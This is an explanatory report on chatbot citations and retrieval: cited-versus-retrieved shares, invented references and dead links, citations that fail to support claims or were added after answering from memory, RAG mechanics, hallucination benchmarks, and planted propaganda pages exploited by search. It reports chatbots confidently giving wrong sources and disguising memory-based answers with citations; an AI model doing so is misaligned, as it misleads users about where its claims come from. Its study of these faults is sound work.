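| Grok | 41 | 0.7 | 2% |
| DeepSeek | 14 | 4.9 | 34% |

Chatbots may reasonably cite only a small share of the pages they retrieve, because many search results are irrelevant or repeat one another. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded which web pages four versions of ChatGPT retrieved and cited between March and July 2026. The fast version of GPT-5.3 retrieved about 19 main pages per answer and cited 5.6. The reasoning version of GPT-5.4, which received a smaller set of questions, retrieved 74 and cited 7.8. A chatbot that searches more thoroughly may therefore cite a smaller share of what it finds. Jiang and colleagues also put each question to GPT-5.5 twenty times, and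 44.5% of the pages appeared in only one run.

Leaving out a citation matters more when the uncited page is the only support for a claim. Amani and colleagues broke answers into single claims and used judge models to check each claim against the cited pages, then against the other pages the search had returned. Citations directly after a claim supported 30% to 46% of all claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims, depending on the platform and setting, had support only in pages the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page, and these claims were the least accurate on average.

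The researchers worry that chatbots use pages without crediting them. Their method can't fully establish this, because the model may have learned the fact during training and stated it without drawing on the page. Either way, the chatbot had retrieved a page that would have let readers check the claim, but the answer didn't show it.

Product design strongly affects how many links appear. Grok cited only 2% of the pages it retrieved in the donated histories, but 26% when the researchers used Grok-4.3 through the developer interface. Some of this gap could come from differences in the questions, the model version or what xAI includes in its exported histories.

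Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, found similar contrasts in about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same question, and all the models had search available. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable source in 92% of their answers, compared with 25% for GPT-4o. Perplexity's Sonar models typically visited ten pages and cited five. For the same question, each extra page visited came with 0.19 to 0.45 extra citations, depending on the model and its search settings. Strauss and colleagues conclude that design, rather than a technical limit, determines how much credit websites get. However, their comparison depends on what each company logs, and OpenAI's logs appeared to list few pages other than those GPT-4o cited.

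### Cost, readability and answers that need no source

Searching takes time and computing power. In the donated histories, ChatGPT sent about three queries each time it searched, and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 averaged almost 12 queries over three rounds. Each round delays the answer and adds text for the model to process. Companies therefore have a motive to limit searches, but there is little direct evidence that this is why models skip them. None of the three sets of OpenAI rules mentions the price or delay of a search, though training could still have taught the models to search sparingly.

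Chatbots may also omit sources because citations interrupt the text. If the people who rank answers during post-training prefer uninterrupted prose, the model will learn to write it. None of these studies tests this explanation.

There is better evidence that many answers need no source. There is nothing to cite in a poem, a translation or a shorter version of the user's own email, and requests like these make up part of the 94% of ChatGPT turns without a search. In the LMArena data, 40% of answers about games and creative writing had no citation, compared with 30% of all answers. But 44% of answers about education also had none, and many of those presumably made factual claims.

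ChatGPT searched less often for health questions than for travel questions, perhaps because medical knowledge changes more slowly than hotel prices. A model can answer a settled medical question correctly without searching, but a patient may still want a source. Most of the search rules for OpenAI's models concern whether the model needs more information, and only GPT-5.3-chat's rules explicitly include the reader's need for sources or links.

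### Does "chatbots rarely cite" still hold?

In late 2026, chatbots still often answer without naming a source. Most turns in the donated histories involved no search, and replies written without a search seldom include a link, although models sometimes produce web addresses from memory. About 5% of the links ChatGPT cited did not come from its search results.

Chatbots now name sources in most answers that use search. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek averaged between 3.5 and 4.9 links in such answers. The 2026 versions of ChatGPT that Jiang and colleagues tested averaged between 5.6 and 7.8 citations, including some supporting pages that users may not see listed separately. Grok's app was the exception, with fewer than one link per answer. Users can also influence whether a chatbot searches. The rules for GPT-5.3-chat require it to search whenever someone explicitly asks it to.

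## When a chatbot gives a source, is it real and does it support the claim?

When a chatbot searches the web, it now usually adds links to its answer, but a link can mislead in three ways. The page may never have existed, it may exist but not support the answer, or it may agree with an answer that the model actually wrote from memory. A chatbot can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a figure for "citation accuracy" is hard to interpret without knowing which fault the testers looked for.

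### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually report two percentages, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents that a search has fetched.) Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that its citations support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the statement beside them. Suppose a chatbot writes five sentences about an imaginary museum and adds six links:

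| Sentence in the answer | Links | Links that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1912. | 1 | 1 |
| It holds 40,000 objects. | 2 | 2 |
| Entry is free on Sundays. | 2 | 1 |
| Its architect also designed the town hall. | 1 | 0 |
| It had 300,000 visitors last year. | 0 | 0 |

Three of the five sentences have support, and four of the six links help:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 67\%$$

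If the chatbot dropped the two useless links, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. Precision alone can therefore make a chatbot look more reliable than it is if it cites sources only for the sentences that are easiest to support. Some studies count only the statements that have a citation, which would raise the museum answer's score from 60% to 75%. Neither recall nor precision measures whether a claim is true, because a page can support the claim and be wrong.

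### How a model invents a reference

Academic references are easy to imitate because nearly all of them list authors, a year, a title and a journal or conference. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model without search fills in this pattern with words that often occur together in a field. In a reference about AI, the surname Vaswani and the conference NeurIPS are both likely because they appear in many real references. For a famous paper, the most likely words usually form the correct reference, because the training text repeated it so often. On an obscure topic, each part may be plausible even though the full reference matches no published work.

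Models often change the details of an invented reference when asked for it again. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites work by Agrawal and colleagues in which models gave inconsistent author lists for invented papers but accurate ones for real papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found that repetition can help identify real references. A reference was real 88.9% of the time when a model gave it in at least two runs of a prompt, and 95.6% of the time when at least three models gave it.

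In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Of the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. Only about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were therefore real and free of such errors.

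Newer models still invent references when they answer from memory. Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked 375,440 of them. The share that matched no real title ranged from 14% for the best model to 95% for the worst. Their software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and rejected a reference if the closest title differed by more than a word or two. This test rarely rejects genuine references, since only 0.4% of those in real papers failed it, but it accepts a real title with the wrong authors.

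Naser tested ten models without web search and checked 69,557 references they gave in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than the older Haiku 3.5. Every model invented more when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, presumably because the training text mentions recent papers less often. No model gave a formal reference unless the prompt asked for one. The rates are probably somewhat too high, because a model with web search rechecked 75 of the supposedly invented references and found that 8 were real.

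Finished chatbot products can also give faulty references. *Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval* (Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista, 2026) examined 400 references from the free versions of eight chatbots. Only 26.5% were entirely accurate, and nearly 40% were flawed or fabricated. Grok and DeepSeek invented none, while Copilot, Perplexity and Claude had the highest failure rates.

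With search switched on, a common fault is citing a real paper with wrong details. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 papers and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a format that scientists' writing software can read. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. If errors in the nine fields were independent, only about a fifth of the entries would have been entirely correct. The errors therefore cluster in the same entries, as they would if a model described the wrong paper.

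Accuracy was 27.7 points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for older, highly cited ones. The models may have relied on memory, or the search tools may not have indexed the newest papers yet. When a separate program fetched the official record and the model used it to revise its entry, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

Chatbots may be inventing entire references less often. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) reports that every attempt to make GPT-5 invent an entire reference failed, although the model's references still had wrong authors and invalid identifiers. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, and the smaller GPT-5-mini still invented about one reference in nine in Naser's test.

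### Links that never existed

A reader who clicks on a dead link can't tell whether the page has disappeared or never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch separate the two cases with the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages:

1. Their software requests each address that the chatbot cited. If the site returns an error or doesn't respond, the link counts as dead.
2. The software makes an exception for error 403, "forbidden", which working sites often send to automated visitors.
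3. It looks up each dead address in the Wayback Machine. A link with an archived copy from any date is stale, and one without a copy counts as hallucinated.

They applied this method to ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of the links were dead, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were hallucinated. The table gives percentages of all links for six of the systems.

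| System | Dead | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

Together, the two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. This difference is better evidence about Google's agent than about deep research in general, because Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links, and OpenAI's had a lower hallucination rate than six of the eight search systems. Google's agent gave an average of 113 links per question, about 15 of them hallucinated, while OpenAI's gave 41, with one or two hallucinated.

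None of the dead links from four OpenAI search models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models wrote some addresses without taking them from search results. The numbers are small, though. GPT-4.1, for example, gave only about 18 dead links.

To compare fields, the researchers collected 168,021 links from three newer models' answers to questions by experts in 32 fields. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. These figures include stale links, and the researchers took the links from records of what the search tools returned, so the differences may have more to do with outdated search indexes than with invented links.

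Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative, but the Wayback Machine does not hold every page. A link to a real page that vanished before the archive saved it would count as hallucinated, which would raise the rates. Ignoring error 403 lowers them, but only very slightly, since almost none of those addresses were dead when the researchers opened a sample in a browser.

The team also released a free program, urlhealth, that a model can use to check its links before it finishes an answer. In a test on 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it. In an earlier sample of such links, 11% were dead, so the true share of dead links after checking was probably between 1%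 and 3%. The small model GPT-5-nano benefited less because it kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. Of its final links, 7.5% did not work.

### Pages that don't support the answer

A chatbot can cite a real source for a false claim or invent a source for a true one. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, includes an example of each. One report stated that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government's case page, which it cited, gives the date as 3 November. In the other example, the text correctly valued Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a page that had never existed. Readers could not verify 10% to 20% of the claims in such reports using the citations.

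For news, the best-known test is the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search listed the original among its first three results.

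Across 1,600 queries, the tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time. The rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times, and 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. The paid Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, because they gave definite answers more often. Licensing deals did not guarantee good results. ChatGPT identified only one of ten articles from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner had a partnership with OpenAI, and did not link to that article.

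Few people use a chatbot to find out where a passage came from, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers also blocked the tools from reading their sites, although a tool could still have responded that it hadn't found the article. The test is good evidence that the search tools of early 2025 often guessed when they failed to find a source, but it doesn't measure how often a link in an ordinary answer supports the text beside it. The EBU's study, which used ordinary news questions a few months later, found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers.

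Two large studies in 2026 checked the links in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and reached very different figures. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected Overviews for trending searches in March and April and split them into 98,020 single claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Of all the claims, 4.1% conflicted with the cited content, and the text that the software could retrieve did not address another 7.0%.

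In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,610 health questions to Google in September and estimated that the pages cited in its AI Overviews supported 56.7% of the statements with a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the AI Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

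The gap between 89% and 57% is probably due in part to the first figure being for single claims and the second for statements, which can contain several claims. Agnoli and colleagues' software found only about seven statements in an average Overview of 283 words. If each claim has an 89% chance of support, independently of the others, a statement with four claims has a $0.89^4$, or 63%, chance of full support. The health questions were also difficult and long, with a median length of 31 words, which may explain more of the gap. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an Overview and how accurate it was by doctors' criteria.

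Older figures also depend on whether they count whole responses or individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. A single unsupported statement means a response is not fully supported, so the larger figures do not mean that most statements were unsupported.

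In deep research reports, a link can work even when the page doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports and used a language model to judge each sentence against the page it cited. For the 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations were relevant to the topic. But the cited pages supported only between 39% (GPT-5 Mini) and 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of these models' sentences.

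The cited pages supported fewer of the models' sentences when the models searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that too many sources overload the model. Their scoring may exaggerate the drop, because it treats a link at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it. If longer searches produced longer passages with fewer links, each cited page would have had to support more sentences.

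Success rates also depend on whether partial support counts. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found that nearly all the papers the agents cited existed. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. The success rate is therefore 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support counts too. With a second judge model, the share of wrong papers was 10.6%.

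### Citations added after the answer

A page can support a claim that the model did not take from it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model may answer "Berlin" from its training and then look for a passage to cite, which they call post-rationalisation. If the passage names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but not faithful, meaning that the passage did not help to produce the answer. Citing a passage about Berlin's nightlife would be incorrect as well as unfaithful. A reader can't detect a correct but unfaithful citation, because the answer looks the same as one taken from the passage.

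*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) adapted Wallat and colleagues' test for a model with 7 billion weights. The model first answered questions using five passages, citing one after each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of the answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

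The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the sentences in three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, and for 3% in a set about other web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57% for a much larger model, but they counted only cases where the planted words reappeared in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan found that such words usually reappear even when nobody has planted them, so the two results are not directly comparable. Their experiment shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. It does not prove that the model answered from memory, because the model could have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage.

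In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They replaced a fact, typically a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and repeated the question. A model that still gave the original fact had used its memory instead of the passages. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. In the four largest models tested, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation, even though none of the retrieved passages still gave the original fact.

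The result depends on how far the new date is from the true one. For one Qwen model, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the date was off by 2 to 5 years, compared with 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is different from ignoring a reliable source. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both dates and objected to the source. The main figures include these cases as answers from the passages.

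Abbas and colleagues argue that software that checks support cannot detect this fault. That is true when the cited page agrees with the answer, because the citation passes however the model arrived at it. In their experiment, however, the passages contradicted the answers from memory, and the software missed the mismatch because of its own weakness. Someone who only wants to confirm a date needs a page that supports it, whether or not the model used that page. Faithfulness matters more when sources disagree, because a model that already has an answer may cite the page that agrees with it and leave out the others.

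### Invented references in published research

Invented references from chatbots have ended up in scientific papers, much as invented cases have reached the courts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, a collection of published journal articles.

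Zhao and colleagues' software first looked for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works and helped correct badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles. Some real references still had no match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, but their share had been stable until late 2022. The researchers therefore counted only the rise above that earlier level. For example, if 0.5% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.9% have none now, the estimated share of hallucinated references is 0.4%.

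By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references in bioRxiv papers were invented, compared with 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. The PubMed Central papers had about 51 references each, so 0.27% is roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued for the rest of the year.

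Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references. Rates were higher in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports the view that language models caused the rise. Small teams and authors with few earlier publications were more likely to cite works that don't exist. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

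This method estimates how many references are invented but cannot identify which ones. The estimate would be too high if anything besides invented references made titles harder to match after 2022. Other features make it too low. The software accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented reference can pass once enough authors have copied it. The count also leaves out real papers cited for claims they don't make, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common than invented references.

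Audits that check suspect references by hand find fewer invalid ones. Xu, Qiu and colleagues confirmed that 739 of the 2.2 million references in AI and computer security papers from 2020 to 2025 were invalid, or about 0.03%. The period includes years before ChatGPT, when such errors already occurred but were less common. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

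Bienz and colleagues compared papers from four supercomputing conferences in 2021 and 2025. They found no references with substantially wrong titles in 2021, but 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. Some were reworded titles of real papers, and the researchers could find no published work matching the rest. None of the papers disclosed using AI to generate citations, although all four conferences required authors to acknowledge any use of AI. One of these unmatched titles was on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post a paper, and was uploaded on the day of the conference's submission deadline. The document had empty figures and used bulleted lists instead of paragraphs.

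## How far does searching for documents reduce factual errors?

A chatbot that reads a relevant page before it answers usually makes fewer errors than one that relies on its weights alone, but the size of the improvement varies widely. In a comparison from early 2026, web search halved one leading model's average hallucination rate and cut another's by 29%. On legal questions, the second model did no better with search than without it. Models also add unsupported details even when the right text is already in the context window.

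### How retrieval works

Patrick Lewis and colleagues named retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2020. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their system found the passages closest to a question, and a language model wrote an answer from them. Many companies now use the same design for chatbots that answer from manuals, contracts or medical guidelines.

Suppose that a ferry company wants its chatbot to answer from the company handbook:

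1. Software splits the handbook into passages, typically a few hundred words long.
2. An embedding model, a program trained to represent the meaning of text in numbers, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. A passenger asks, "What does it cost to bring my dog?" The embedding model turns this question into a vector too.
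4. The software ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the vector of the question.
5. It puts the best few passages into the language model's context window, with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages.
6. The language model writes the answer.

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between the question's vector $q$ and a passage's vector $d$:

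$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With vectors of only two numbers, and (0.6, 0.8) for the question, the ranking might look like this:

| Passage | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pets travel in the kennels on deck 5 for £18 each way. | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| Foot passengers pay £32 each way. | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
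| The café on deck 7 opens at six. | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 |

All these vectors have a length of 1, so the first similarity is $0.6\times0.8 + 0.8\times0.6 = 0.96$. The passage about pets ranks first although it contains neither "dog" nor "cost", and a search for the passenger's exact words would have missed it. If the software adds the top two passages to the prompt, the prompt contains both fares and the model should answer £18.

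But the split could have fallen in the middle of the first passage, separating the mention of kennels from their price. The software might then retrieve the half about kennels without the price. The only fare in the context window would be £32, and the model might well quote it.

A chatbot with web search uses a search engine in place of the stored handbook, and current models plan the search themselves. The model writes a query, reads the results, and then either opens a page, tries different search terms or answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to check facts automatically. For each claim, the software fetches five search results, and a language model decides whether they are enough to judge the claim. If not, the model rewrites the query and searches again, for up to five rounds. The software opens the most promising pages, including PDFs, and an embedding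 model selects roughly 1,500 words for the final judgment.

### The same model with and without search

Search helps a great deal with short questions whose answers are stated on a web page. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of the test's own answers may be faulty, which leaves little room for improvement. Without search, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on the closed-book part of the FACTS suite and 73.2% on the search part, although the two parts use different questions.

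Search can remove few errors on well-documented topics, because chatbots already make few without it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports a hallucination rate of around 1% without browsing on LongFact, a test of long factual answers.

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to stay hard for models that can search and to be closer to real use. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness will testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic spoke of leaving to visit his mother a thousand miles away, and the question is whether the court can hear this testimony. After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every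 question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

In law, research and medicine, the software samples up to five claims from each answer and checks whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In programming, the whole answer counts as a hallucination if it tells the user to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. The table therefore gives percentages of claims in the first three rows and percentages of answers in the fourth.

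| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search greatly reduced both models' error rates in research and medicine. The rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus in programming, but these small increases could be due to chance. In law, reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. Without search, its error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at a low reasoning setting, 33.5% at the default and 25.7% at the highest, so errors did not fall steadily as reasoning increased.

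These figures count a true claim with the wrong citation as a failure. A model without search has to cite from memory, which even good models do badly. The figures without search therefore overstate how often the models made false claims, and part of the gain from search comes from better citations.

Fan and colleagues found that, for research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims without support in the cited work fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Search nearly solved the problem of finding a real paper, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond the cited paper or contradicted it.

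One reason may be that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from their search results. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Some of Claude's lead may therefore come from choosing pages it could read in full.

Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The hallucination rate rose from turn to turn in the fields with citations but fell in programming, because follow-up questions there usually narrowed the task from building a program to fixing one function.

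The automatic judge also makes errors. In a sample of just over 120 claims, it agreed with the verdict of two human readers on 87.9% of decisions about content, while the readers agreed with each other on 92.5%. Since the same judge scored every column of the table, the differences between columns are more trustworthy than any single rate. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the rates describe the models available at the start of 2026. Amani and colleagues used a different measure in their experiment with ordinary ChatGPT messages and also found that search improved accuracy for most models, though not for Claude.

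### Summarising a supplied text

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a test that involves no searching. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles to summarise, one at a time. The articles range from news stories to technical manuals and are up to 32,000 tokens long. Vectara prompts the model to use only the information in the passage, infer nothing, keep the summary under a fifth of the original length, and decline if the text is unreadable or insufficient.

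A detection program then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model declined to summarise. Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, because a model could lower its hallucination rate by declining difficult articles.

When the current version of the test appeared in late 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. The far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for long or complex articles. They were also much higher than in the previous version, but that version used 1,000 easier articles, so the rise can't be used to judge whether models got worse.

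The error rate per summary is much higher than the rate per claim. If a summary makes ten claims and each has the same independent chance of being unsupported, a 13.6% rate of faulty summaries corresponds to about 1.5% of claims. That is a small fraction of the rates in HalluHard, where the model had to find its own sources and answer specialist questions. Having the right text in the context window evidently removes most errors, but a company that summarises a thousand documents a day would still produce about 136 faulty summaries daily, which would be a serious problem.

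Surprisingly, a small model did best. Stronger models may have done worse because they draw more inferences from what they read, which the prompt forbids, but the test doesn't establish this. Some of the faults may also be harmless, since adding a true fact from memory breaks the rules but doesn't mislead anyone.

A model that rarely guesses in closed-book tests can still add unsupported facts to a summary. On AA-Omniscience in late 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.1 Opus gave false answers far less often than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro when they couldn't give the right one. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same family, had an error rate above 10% on summaries, as did GPT-5. A closed-book test requires a model to detect that it lacks a fact, while a summary requires it to leave out facts that aren't in the source, including any it learned in training.

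The choice of judge matters here as well. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe Vectara's original test and say they looked for another method because detection programs have limitations. Their alternative, FaithJudge, is a language model that is given examples of summaries with errors marked by people before it judges a new one. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives error rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates aren't comparable with those on the newer leaderboard, because the models are older and the texts are different, but both methods of judging show that unsupported detail is common. Vectara sells its detector and a program that corrects unsupported text, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

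### When the search finds no good page

Software that ranks passages by how closely they match a question can return results even when none of them is relevant. If a passenger asked about the tides, the ferry company's software would still return its three closest passages, and the language model would have to detect that none of them helped. The search tools in the Tow Center's test of early 2025 often guessed when they had found nothing useful.

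A short experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that a failed search does the most harm when the question is about something real but obscure. They asked models 350 brief questions, some about invented papers and artworks and others about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. The models were more likely to give false answers about the real items than about the invented ones, where they more often declined to answer. Fan and colleagues think that a real item leaves just enough trace in the training text to prompt a guess. A search may also find little about such an item, leaving the model to rely on that trace.

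A search can also find the right page but miss the relevant part. Many search services return only a short excerpt, and the decisive information may be in a table or footnote further down. An earlier fact checker, SAFE, read only such excerpts. It agreed with human readers on 81.8% of decisions about content, compared with 87.9% for the HalluHard judge, which opens whole pages and keeps searching until it has enough evidence. The difference is only about seven claims in a sample of about 120, but it is in the expected direction.

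Searching longer is less certain to reduce factual errors when the model has to write a long report. In Onweller and colleagues' experiment, the share of supported sentences fell sharply as the models made more tool calls.

### Unreliable and planted pages

Similarity measures whether a passage is about the question, not whether it is true, so a false page can score as well as a true one. A false page may even rank higher when a user asks why an imaginary event happened, because the pages that best match the wording are likely to be those that spread the story.

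Some publishers exploit this. In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories from Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of 450 answers, and 56 of the answers linked to the network's own pages. Those links suggest that the chatbots' searches had picked up planted pages. It is harder to tell whether the other false answers came from searches or from training text. Some of the prompts pushed for a false answer. NewsGuard also sells ratings of news sources, which the audit helps to advertise.

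Its audit that August was no more encouraging, but in the 2026 test with NPR, chatbots debunked most of the foreign propaganda they were shown. This shows that a chatbot can reject a false story that is widely available online, but it doesn't prove that companies have fixed the weakness, because the questions were different.

Small planted errors may be harder to catch than false stories. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment with altered dates, one Qwen model nearly always accepted dates that were only a few years off. A reader with no other information would also have trusted the passages.

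A developer can block known propaganda sites or favour established publishers. Requiring several sources to agree offers limited protection, because a network of 150 sites can publish the same false claim on many of them.

### Retracted papers

Retracted papers are a particular problem because they were once respectable sources. After a journal withdraws a paper, copies remain online, other papers still cite it, and nothing in its text shows that anything is wrong.

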